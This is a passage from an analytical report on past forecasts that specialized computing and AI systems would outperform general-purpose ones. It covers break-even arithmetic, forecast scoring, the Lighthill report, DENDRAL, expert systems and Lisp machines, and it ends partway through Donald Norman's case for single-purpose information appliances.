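# Forecasts that specialized systems would beat general-purpose ones, and how they turned out

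## What these forecasts claim and how to score them

An engineer can design a machine for one task or for many. A pocket calculator only does arithmetic, while a laptop can do almost anything someone has written a program for. The narrow design usually works faster or uses less power, but the broad one has more potential buyers, whose money pays for its improvement. Since the 1970s, researchers, companies and market analysts have publicly predicted which design would win in robotics, software, computing devices and machine learning, and many of them expected the narrow one to win. The dispute has now moved to artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect AI to remain a collection of separate services with limited jobs, while others expect a few general systems to take over most of the work.

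The older predictions are hard to score because forecasters meant different things by "winning" and few named a measure or a date.

### Specialists and generalists

A specialist is a system designed or trained for one task or one narrow domain. A generalist is a single system that performs many different tasks with little or no rebuilding for each. Most real systems fall between the two. A four-function calculator is close to the specialist end, since users can't make it do other tasks, such as sorting a list of names. A spreadsheet is much broader, since the same program can keep accounts, plan rosters and fit curves, as long as the user writes the formulas and the work fits into a grid. A language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to continue a passage, is broader still. It can translate, write code and answer legal questions, and the user switches tasks by typing a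 different request, but it can't do physical tasks such as carrying a box.

A single product can also combine a specialized use with general-purpose hardware. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new chip maker, for the electronics of a calculator. According to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018), Intel built a universal processor and programmed it to behave as a calculator. That chip, the 4004 of 1971, was the first commercial chip to contain a universal processor. Many later products have the same structure, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that many applications favor general-purpose hardware running domain-specific software.

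A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data, and that the developer or its customers then use or adapt for many tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples from one task or domain, which makes it more specialized. A company that uses a different trained model for each task practices model specialization. If it instead gives copies of one general model different narrow jobs, such as drafting contracts and checking invoices, it practices role specialization. Either arrangement can produce a bounded service, an AI system that does a defined job with limited scope, time and resources. A forecaster may therefore correctly predict that AI will consist of bounded services but wrongly expect those services to use specialized models.

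In this report, "absorption" means that a general-purpose system takes over a specialized system's function as one of its own features, as the smartphone did with the calculator.

### Four claims that forecasters run together

Someone who predicts that specialized systems will win may mean that they will perform better at their task, cost less or have more users, or that the technology as a whole will consist of many separate narrow systems. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

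The most common mismatch is between performance and use, where a specialized system performs better but few people adopt it. According to *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer architecture research, specialized hardware can cut the energy per operation by as much as 10,000 times compared with software on a general-purpose chip. The report found that such hardware had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and mobile video playback. An engineer who forecast that dedicated circuits would use less energy than processors would have been right, but the forecast would have been a poor guide to what most firms bought. Similarly, researchers have shown large speed gains from stripped-down operating systems that leave each application to manage the hardware for itself, yet Linux remains a conventional general-purpose system. In *The Case for Automated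 Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) argue that people deploy a specialized system only when the gain exceeds the cost of building it. They do not think the researchers exaggerated the gains.

Claims about how a system is organized are the hardest to define precisely, as a project on SAT solvers shows. These programs determine whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Researchers had an AI coding agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. Including the time needed to check the answers, these specialists ran about five times faster on average than the best of four past competition winners on each family, although they fell short of it on roughly a third of the families. The researchers then combined more than a hundred prototype specialists into one general-purpose solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT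 Competition. Users see a single general-purpose program, but it is built from many specialists, so the win could be counted for either side. Eric Drexler's 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it treats general intelligence as a property of many coordinated services that need not reside in one agent.

### When a specialist pays

The cost claim allows some arithmetic. Suppose that a company wants to sort incoming messages. A specialist costs F to build and c for each use. An existing generalist costs a to adapt to the job and g for each use. Over n uses the company pays F + cn for the specialist and a + gn for the generalist, so if F is larger than a and g is larger than c, the specialist is cheaper once

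n > (F − a) / (g − c).

With F = $2 million, a = $50,000, g = $0.02 and c = $0.002, the difference in fixed cost is $1.95 million and the saving per use is 1.8 cents. The specialized system becomes cheaper overall after about 108 million uses. A bank or a search company might reach that number, but a hospital or a law firm would not.

The break-even point depends heavily on the generalist's price, g. If g drops from 2 cents to 1 cent, it rises to about 244 million uses. At 0.4 cents it is 975 million, even though the specialist still costs half as much per use. So a generalist can cost less overall while remaining more expensive to run, if the specialist's saving per use is too small to repay the cost of building it.

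A fall in F, by contrast, favors the specialist, and coding agents have made F very small for some tasks. The solvers that Green and colleagues commissioned took an average of an hour and a half and $37 each to produce. At the per-use prices in the example, and with no adaptation cost for the generalist, a $37 specialist would pay for itself after about 2,060 uses. Green and colleagues limit their method to tasks with varied workloads, a measurable objective and results that a program can check efficiently. SAT solving meets all three conditions, but writing an operating system does not, because nobody has an automatic way to confirm that a new one is correct.

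Time matters as much as volume. Suppose that a specialist starts with a performance lead of L times and then stands still, while the generalist improves at a rate r per year. The generalist draws level after

t = ln L / ln(1 + r) years.

A tenfold lead lasts about 5.7 years if the generalist improves by 50% a year and about 30 years if it improves by 8%. A twofold lead lasts about 1.7 and 9 years at those rates. Computing has had periods of both fast and slow improvement. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) recounts that while general-purpose chips were improving fast, each new generation soon erased the benefit of specialized hardware, and the few attempts to build specialized research supercomputers were short-lived and financially unsustainable. US government price data cited by Thompson and Spanuth show that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8%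 in 2008–2013.

Forecasters rarely know r in advance, and for AI even experienced ones have guessed too low. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks. Subject experts gave 24.6%. A forecaster who underestimates r by a similar margin will expect specialists to keep their lead much longer than they do.

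The formula also assumes that the specialist never improves. If it improves at rate s, the denominator becomes ln((1 + r)/(1 + s)). A tenfold lead then lasts about 16 years if the generalist gains 50% a year and the specialist 30%. The lead lasts forever if the specialist improves at least as fast as the generalist, which can easily happen when the specialist is a fine-tuned copy of the generalist and its makers rebuild it on each new version.

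Other omitted factors can't be expressed as a rate. An error in a pacemaker does more harm than any saving per use could offset, and regulators often approve a device for one stated purpose, which favors a system with a narrow, testable job. Integration tends to favor a general-purpose system, since a firm that already runs one avoids another contract, login and maintenance team.

### The published model for computer chips

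Thompson and Spanuth combine volume and time in one calculation. They consider a buyer who can spend a given sum either on one specialized chip or on a series of ever-better universal chips, and they ask which purchase delivers more total computation over the period T that the money covers. The specialized chip is the better choice when

P<sub>s</sub> / P<sub>u</sub> ≥ (e<sup>kT</sup> − 1) / (kT), with k = ln(1 + r).

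Here P<sub>s</sub>/P<sub>u</sub> is the initial speed-up and r is again the universal chip's annual improvement. The period T depends on volume because a smaller production run spreads the design cost over fewer chips, making each one more expensive. In the model, T = (m/2)(1 + F/(vN)), where m is the four years a buyer keeps a universal chip, F is a fixed cost of $30 million, v is a variable cost of $50 per chip and N is the number of chips. Solving for N gives the production run at which specialization breaks even.

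| Initial speed-up | Chips needed when universal chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 | about 15,000 |
| 10 times | about 167,000 | about 27,000 |
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | about 81,000 |

In a 2021 article, Thompson and Spanuth used this drop in the threshold to support their own forecast that computing would fragment into specialized domains.

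The tenfold case at 48% shows how their test differs from the simple catch-up formula. With 167,000 chips, T is about 9.2 years, and the universal chip catches up after 5.9. The buyer of the specialized chip is ahead until then, behind for the remaining 3.3 years, and breaks even overall. A specialized system may therefore be a sensible purchase even if a general-purpose one later overtakes it.

The right-hand column is less reliable. The formula gives 27,000 chips at 8% only if the specialized chip stays in service for about 46 years, and 15,000 only if it stays in service for 82, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. A realistic service life would raise the thresholds, but they would still change in the same direction. The table also leaves out software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting code for a new chip costs $11 a line, or about $500 million for a program the size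 of Microsoft Office, and they point out that this expense discourages users from switching in either direction.

The speed at which a general technology improves may also explain why specialized electric motors permanently replaced general-purpose ones. In the 1910s motors were so expensive that the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal one for $11.50, which a household could attach to various manual appliances. A sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Today every appliance has its own motor, and a blender's may be 350 times as powerful as a hand-held fan's. Thompson and Spanuth argue that motors differed from computers because they improved slowly: powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap ones stayed weak, so no single design could suit both appliances.

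### Scoring a forecast

The measured accuracy of technology forecasts depends on what counts as success. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military equipment in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A prediction counted as true if a system of the kind had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. The success rate was 81% counting every forecast that was at least half right, and 89% counting those that pointed to a still-promising line of research.

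*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) scored technology forecasts by later sales. *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, had named 40 "breakthrough technologies" in its lists of 2001 and 2003–2005. By about 2015, four of them had markets above $10 billion. So did eight technologies missing from the lists, including smartphones and cloud computing.

We can't infer much about who forecasts better from the gap between 76% and 10%, because Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed, while Funk checked whether it sold. Forecasts about specialized systems should likewise be scored by what they claim, using test results for claims about performance and sales or usage figures for claims about use.

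A usable record of a forecast therefore has five parts: who made it and when, the exact claim, the measure and deadline, the outcome, and a verdict, which takes one of five values. The exact claim includes its hedges. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "possible, if research succeeds" into flat assertions, which makes the forecasts easier to count but makes the forecasters sound more confident than they were.

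| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The outcome met the claim, on the forecaster's own measure, by the deadline |
| Held for a time | The claim came true and later ceased to be true |
| Held in part | One part of the claim, or one field it covered, came true and another did not |
| Failed | The deadline passed without the outcome, or events went clearly the other way |
| Still open | The deadline lies ahead, or the evidence does not yet decide |

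Deadlines need some tolerance. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's time span in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late, which is a reasonable allowance. If a forecaster gave no date, a verdict can only describe the situation in December 2026.

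Failed technology forecasts are common. Kott and Perconti report that, even with that allowance, Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel graded 100 predictions from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely. A poor record for forecasters who backed specialized systems is therefore informative only when compared with the record of those who backed general-purpose ones, scored under the same rules.

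### Biases in the record

Famous failures are easy to find because people enjoy repeating them, but they rarely quote correct, unremarkable forecasts, such as that washing machines would keep their own controllers. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias by choosing three science fiction writers whose fame did not rest on their predictions. Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Robert Heinlein nearer 35%. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded other people more strictly and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Because these results differ so much, the share of failures in any hand-gathered collection cannot be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail in general.

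Vague claims make forecasters look more accurate than they are, because a claim like "there will always be a place for specialized tools" can never turn out false. Funk had to drop seven of the 40 breakthroughs because their names were too broad to match to any market. Predictions about AI have been vaguer than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the historical ones as largely informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking.

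Many forecasters also sold the kind of product their forecasts favored. Michael Stonebraker, who predicted in 2005 that specialized engines would displace the all-purpose database, founded companies that made them. Thompson and Spanuth list speed-ups of 5 to 35 times for graphics processors, using figures from NVIDIA, the leading manufacturer of those chips. A commercial interest is a reason to look for independent measurements, but it does not make a forecast wrong. Gordon Moore hoped his prediction of ever more transistors on a chip would help sell chips, and the prediction held for decades.

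The hardest problem is that categories change after the forecast. Thompson and Spanuth class the graphics processor as the most common type of specialized processor, while *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* lists general-purpose graphics units among the emerging universal computers. Either side can therefore count the most important chip in AI as a success. Funk's grading has a milder version of this problem, because two of the magazine's four successes, "data mining" and "power grid control", reached $10 billion only after he searched for them as "big data" and "smart grid". It is safest to classify a system by what it could do when the forecaster wrote, and to record any later change in its capabilities as part of the outcome.

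## General problem solvers, the Lighthill report and expert systems, 1959 to 1993

The earliest prominent forecasts about AI favored general-purpose systems. In *Report on a general problem-solving program*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) presented the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. Herbert Simon had already described the ambition behind it in a 1957 talk, saying that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016).

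### How GPS worked and why it stalled

GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an action, called an operator, that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be applied, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a situation where it could, and used the same method on the subgoal.

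Suppose a traveler at home in London wants to be in Edinburgh. The difference is about 400 miles, which the table pairs with trains, but the traveler must be at a station to take one. The station is two miles away, a distance the table pairs with taxis, but a taxi requires cash and the traveler has none. The table pairs a lack of cash with a cash machine, and there is one across the street. The plan is now complete: walk to the machine, withdraw money, take the taxi, take the train. The procedure is not specific to travel. It can search for a proof in logic if formulas replace the locations and rules of inference replace the vehicles.

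This approach failed on larger problems because the number of possible sequences of steps grows so quickly. If ten operators apply in every situation and a solution takes twelve steps, a program that tries everything faces a trillion sequences. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Means-ends analysis slows it by ignoring operators that don't address the current difference. If the table narrows the choice from ten operators to two at each step, there are only 4,096 sequences of twelve steps. But a table that good contains a lot of knowledge about the problem, which a person had to supply. Translating a problem into a form that GPS accepted was also hard, and *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell,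 1967) is a conference paper on that difficulty.

Simon and several other researchers attached dates to their hopes, which makes them easy to score. All the forecasts below come from Muehlhauser's collection.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960: within twenty years machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
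| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962: intelligent machines will bring explosive progress in science by about 1978 | 1978 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Failed |

All of these forecasts would still have failed if each had been given 30% more time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it was a specialized system that relied on chips made only for chess.

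Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast by quoting it without its context. Simon was describing what machines would be technically able to do. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some unstructured problem solving and face-to-face services. That part of the forecast has proved far more accurate than the famous sentence.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The table omits this prediction, the most extreme of the period, because Minsky denied making it, and the article contains enough other errors to make his denial credible.

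Many of Minsky's colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. The first group was wrong. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022, when the best language models could discuss most subjects but could not yet do a day's skilled work unaided, so the third group was probably the most accurate.

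### Lighthill's case against the general-purpose robot

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. He spent two months on his survey and finished it in July 1972. The council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

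Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C used computers to build theories of the nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was building robots that mimic human abilities such as coordinating hand and eye, using language or solving everyday problems. He found respectable progress in automation and in research on the nervous system, though less than researchers had hoped, and very little in the bridge category.

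In his survey, Lighthill mainly argued that programs worked in proportion to how much knowledge of a particular subject people had built into them. Chess programs played like good amateurs at county clubs, and he credited that modest success to the human skill that went into their formulas for evaluating a position. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on real problems, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion. He thought it would also block any attempt to extend the best language program of the day, by Terry Winograd of MIT, which could converse only about colored blocks on an imaginary table. AI also had to compete with conventional engineering. One British company had used ordinary control technology to build an automatic landing system, which the regulator had certified only once convinced that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

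Lighthill therefore forecast that AI would undergo "fission" over the next 25 years. Each kind of automation would become more specialized and grow closer to the industry that used it, while research on the nervous system would join psychology and neurobiology. Research meant to bridge the two would lose prestige and then funding. He also reported that people who had studied the work generally believed that highly generalized systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, would not appear in the twentieth century. Some scientists who wrote to him disagreed and suggested that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

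The BBC filmed a debate on the survey at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. According to AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, Lighthill faced Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and John McCarthy of Stanford, who had created Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The title of the program's opening text, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, was the claim Lighthill had come to defend.

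McCarthy's main objection was that Lighthill had left out the actual subject of AI. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) defines AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from both their applications and the ways people or animals realize them. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* gives the example of chess, which seems to require looking ahead whether the player consists of neurons or transistors. Researchers can therefore study looking ahead for its own sake. In the council's volume, N. S. Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the related argument that the B in Lighthill's category names should stand for basic research, and doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it.

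McCarthy also answered the example of the landing system. He argued that it worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip would require AI, because the system would first have to find the strip, and there might be cows or potholes on it. Specialized systems depend on conditions like those at the prepared runway. The conventional system was better than a human pilot as long as people kept its surroundings simple, and its safety record was not evidence of how it would perform if they didn't.

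McCarthy conceded a good deal about general-purpose programs, though. He complained that researchers periodically devised general schemes, such as GPS, that were supposed to handle any problem once someone supplied the relevant knowledge. The inventors then published mistaken predictions about what computers would achieve and by when. He still thought that one such scheme would most likely "eventually prove adequate". If a modern language model counts, that undated forecast was partly right. The model is a general scheme, but it acquires most of its knowledge from text instead of having people supply it. McCarthy had also bet £250 that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year.

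The survey had a large effect in Britain. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. According to an overview published with the report, the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. A new national effort began only after a meeting in September 1982, which led to funding under the government's Alvey Programme for "intelligent knowledge-based systems," the kind of knowledge-heavy program that Lighthill had praised.

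Lighthill's influence also makes his forecast harder to score, because a forecast that a field will lose its funding is partly self-fulfilling when the funder commissioned it. Bushell adds that the historian Jon Agar found signs that the council had steered Lighthill firmly toward the findings it expected. The evidence from abroad is mixed. The US military research agency cut its AI spending at about the same time, but Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher and historian of the field, regards 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

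The 25 years covered by Lighthill's forecast ended in 1997, and by then most of it had come true. As he predicted, no program could solve problems across a wide field. The successes were narrow, such as Deep Blue and the neural networks that read handwritten amounts on bank checks. His prediction that AI would split into separate fields was partly right. Specialists in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and methods, but AI survived as a single field with its own textbooks and general conferences. British basic research had recovered long before.

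The verdicts change if the forecasts are judged over 50 years. By 2022 a single language model could translate, write programs and converse on almost any subject, so the claim about general-purpose programs had held only for a time. The forecast of fission had failed outright. Neural networks, which Lighthill had placed with research on the nervous system, had become the standard tool of automation. These verdicts aren't quite fair to Lighthill, who considered speculation beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention. They apply better to people who kept using his argument after 1997.

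Modern readers can also misunderstand Lighthill's use of "robot", which covered Winograd's program even though it had no body. Language models are therefore fair evidence against his claim that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Machines that do physical work have developed separately and more slowly.

### DENDRAL and the value of narrow knowledge

The best evidence for specialized systems came from DENDRAL, a program that Lighthill had singled out as an excellent example. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971) described it in *On Generality and Problem Solving*. DENDRAL works out the structure of an unknown molecule from a mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules with an electron beam and records the number of fragments of each weight. A chemist then has to infer how the atoms fit together.

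DENDRAL's general method had two stages. The Structure Generator listed every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms. The Predictor then used the theory of mass spectrometry to calculate the spectrum each arrangement would produce, and the program ranked the candidates by how well their spectra fitted the real one. The method worked for any molecule in its range, which the paper limited to molecules without rings, but it generated too many candidates and each test took too much computation. For the amino acid leucine, the program generated 288 candidates out of about 10,000 conceivable structures, and the right answer tied for second place.

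The researchers then added a Planner, which applied special rules for each family of molecules before the search began. One rule identifies ketones, which have a carbon-oxygen group, of weight 28, between two chains of atoms. A ketone tends to break next to this group, which may stay with either chain, so the spectrum should contain two peaks whose weights add up to the weight of the molecule plus 28. Butanone, for example, weighs 72, and its two fragments weigh 43 and 57, which add up to 100. If at least one of these two peaks is high, and the peaks 28 below each of them (here 15 and 29) are both high, the program classifies the molecule as a ketone and can ignore all other structures in the search.

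The effect on the search was very large, especially when the program also had data from a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which showed how many methyl groups the molecule contained.

| Molecule | Possible structures | Left after rules for the mass spectrum | Left after adding NMR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-pentyl amine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl amine | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
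| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

The amine problems took about half a second each on average. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialized rules could be as much as 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. The table shows that the rules weren't solely responsible for the results, since they left more than a million candidates for the largest molecule until the program used data from the second instrument. DENDRAL matched or beat human experts on a few families of molecules, but on most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse".

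The paper placed these results in a debate about how to build a general problem solver. Edward Feigenbaum had suggested in 1968 that something like a law of nature made general programs weak and specialized ones powerful. Newell, who co-created GPS, wrote in 1969 that there was "evidently" an inverse relationship between a method's generality and its power. One response was the "big switch" hypothesis, which held that a general system is an array of specialists with a switch that selects the right one for each problem. The SAT solver that Green and colleagues assembled from more than a hundred prototypes has a similar structure.

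DENDRAL had such a switch, but its makers drew a more moderate conclusion from it. They thought the most important setting might be the default, which called the general methods when no specialized one applied. They also wrote a program that used the general theory of mass spectrometry to deduce specialized rules for new families. Looking back on the project in *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) described this automation of knowledge-gathering as the project's route to generality.

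Feigenbaum later noted that the 1971 paper was the first to publish the slogan "knowledge is power". *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) turned the idea into the knowledge principle, which states that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. The principle doesn't require that knowledge to be narrow, though people often read it as an argument for specialists. In the 1970s the knowledge had to be narrow because a person typed in every rule. The knowledge principle has held, but the supposed law that generality reduces power held only until models began to learn many subjects at once.

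### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Programs that followed DENDRAL's example became known as expert systems. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the work of building them knowledge engineering, and reported that several had reached expert level in scientific and medical inference. The best-known medical one was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion follows. Three invented rules in the same style show how it worked:

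- If the bacterium stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- If the infection probably entered through the gut, then the bacterium is *Bacteroides* (0.5).
- If the bacterium is *Bacteroides*, then recommend a drug that is active against it.

The program works backward from the question. To recommend a drug, it must apply a rule like the third, which depends on the identity of the bacterium. It therefore finds the first two rules, which establish identity, and prompts the doctor for the facts they require. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain, the oxygen and the gut, but only 80% confident about the shape. The first rule's conditions are together only as certain as the weakest one, so the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second rule contributes 0.5. The program combines supporting evidence a and b with the formula a + b(1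 − a), which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. That is enough to trigger the third rule, and the program can justify its advice by listing the rules it used.

The procedure that chains rules together contains no medical knowledge, so an engineer could replace the rules about bacteria with rules about engine faults and keep the rest. Like Intel's calculator chip, an expert system was general machinery specialized entirely by what people loaded into it. It also had no knowledge beyond its rules. Given a patient with a viral fever, a system using the three rules above would still search for a bacterium, because those rules cover no other kind of cause.

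### The boom of the 1980s

According to Nilsson, AI researchers moved from general problem solvers to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because the general problem had turned out to be so hard. Newell (1983) wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that the field advanced largely by tackling one task after another. The forecasts also changed. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs, and he knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

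The first commercial success was R1, later called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders. The job suited rules because each order had to include every part that the customer's chosen parts required. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 the company had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year.

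Those figures work out to average savings of about $100,000 a year per DuPont system, a small fraction of what XCON saved. By the break-even reasoning for specialized systems, a program that saves so little is worthwhile only if it is cheap to build and maintain. XCON handled a large manufacturer's orders, and few other tasks had that much volume.

The AI industry, including expert systems, vision systems, robots and specialized hardware, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Japan ended the project without producing the machines it had promised.

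A 1984 article in *Fortune* reported that enthusiasts expected medical specialists to pool their knowledge in a system better than any doctor. The article predicted that such developments were many years away, and that expert systems would improve on human experts only in applications that were "very specialized and very few". This proved correct for systems made of hand-written rules. In the same year, the AI researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that excessive expectations might end in an "AI winter". The market for expert systems collapsed toward the end of the decade, and the downturn became known by that name.

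### Why the specialists declined

While the boom was still under way, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd identified two limits of expert systems in *CYC* (1985). The systems were brittle, failing on problems their builders had not foreseen, and they took a great deal of labor to build. DENDRAL's makers had run into the labor problem fifteen years earlier, when writing the rules for one family of molecules required a chemist, a programmer and many rounds of testing.

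Maintaining an expert system added to its cost. Every new product or drug called for new rules, and each new rule could conflict with any of the old ones. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that could interact, and one with 1,000 has 499,500, too many to check by hand. The expense also recurred in every field, because rules written about bacteria couldn't be reused in banking.

Douglas Lenat tried to build a general system, also from hand-written knowledge. His Cyc project, which he started in 1984 and ran at MCC, set out to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. The 1987 paper justified this with the "breadth hypothesis", which holds that a program in an unexpected situation has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading. According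 to a history of the project on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough, but it never came.

Cyc's failure suggests that narrowness was not the only reason expert systems declined. If it had been, a broad system built in the same way should have done much better. Cyc and the expert systems shared another weakness, which was that people had to write everything down. Systems that learn from data removed that limit, and Rich Sutton drew this lesson for AI research in general in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

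The computers built for AI programs declined along with the market they served. Lisp programs check data types as they run and reclaim unused memory automatically, which made them slow on the ordinary processors of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT designed a machine with hardware for these tasks, and companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines through the 1980s. By the end of the decade, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough and could also run other software.

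The catch-up formula shows how quickly this can happen. In a hypothetical case, a Lisp machine of 1981 ran Lisp five times as fast as a general workstation of the same price, and workstations improved by 50% a year. If the Lisp machine had not improved, its lead would have lasted ln 5 / ln 1.5, or about four years. If its makers had improved it by 20% a year, the lead would have lasted 7.2 years, until 1988. They would have struggled to match the workstations' 50% because they sold far fewer machines and so had far less money to design new chips.

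Narrow expert systems were commercially useful, as forecast, but they supported a separate industry only for a time. Much of the technology survived inside other software. Programmers still write if-then rules to calculate taxes or check insurance claims, though few of them would call the result AI. Cyc's own company has relied entirely on commercial work for its income since 2016, and according to the same history, all the known commercial uses of its system rely on standard methods, including those of expert systems. Lisp's influence spread further than the machines built to run it. McCarthy noted in his reply to Lighthill that other programming languages had already adopted Lisp's conditional expressions and its functions that call themselves, and today nearly every general-purpose language has both.

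## Single-purpose devices against the PC and the smartphone, 1991 to 2022

Forecasters soon predicted the decline of the general-purpose computers that had displaced the Lisp machine. In October 1991 Paul Saffo, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future in California, wrote an article for *The New York Times* called "Farewell, PC – What's Next?" In the central passage, preserved in Elon University's predictions database, he expected the next revolution to come from better-connected desktop workstations and from "information appliances", portable tools that would each specialize in an everyday task such as keeping a calendar. He predicted that these appliances would look nothing like a PC and be almost cheap enough to throw away, and that within a few years people would carry many kinds of them in their pockets, bags and cars.

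Saffo was right for a while that people would carry several devices in their pockets. In the mid-2000s many people carried a phone, a music player and a camera, and some also carried an organizer or a navigation unit. None of these became disposable, and within another decade the smartphone had replaced most of them. Saffo had allowed that the desktop computer might survive, but later forecasters did not.

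### Norman's case against the machine for everything

Donald Norman, a psychologist who had led Apple's Advanced Technology Group, made the fullest argument for single-purpose devices. In *The Invisible Computer* (1998), he proposed starting again with information appliances, each built for one activity and able to share information with the others. Jef Raskin, who originated Apple's Macintosh project, coined the term in 1978, according to *Science of the appliance* (Durham, 1998).

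Norman's chapter *What's Wrong with the PC?* traces the PC's complexity to three causes. The first is the number of tasks. Every activity has to use the same screen, keyboard and pointing device, so the design is a compromise for all of them. Norman compared the PC to a Swiss Army knife, which is handy in the wilderness, but at home he much preferred a real screwdriver and corkscrew. The second is the number of users. Each person needs only a few of a program's commands, but different people need different ones, so a product for the whole world must include them all. Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997. The third is the business model. A customer who is happy with a word processor has no reason to buy another, so software companies add features every year and keep all the old ones.

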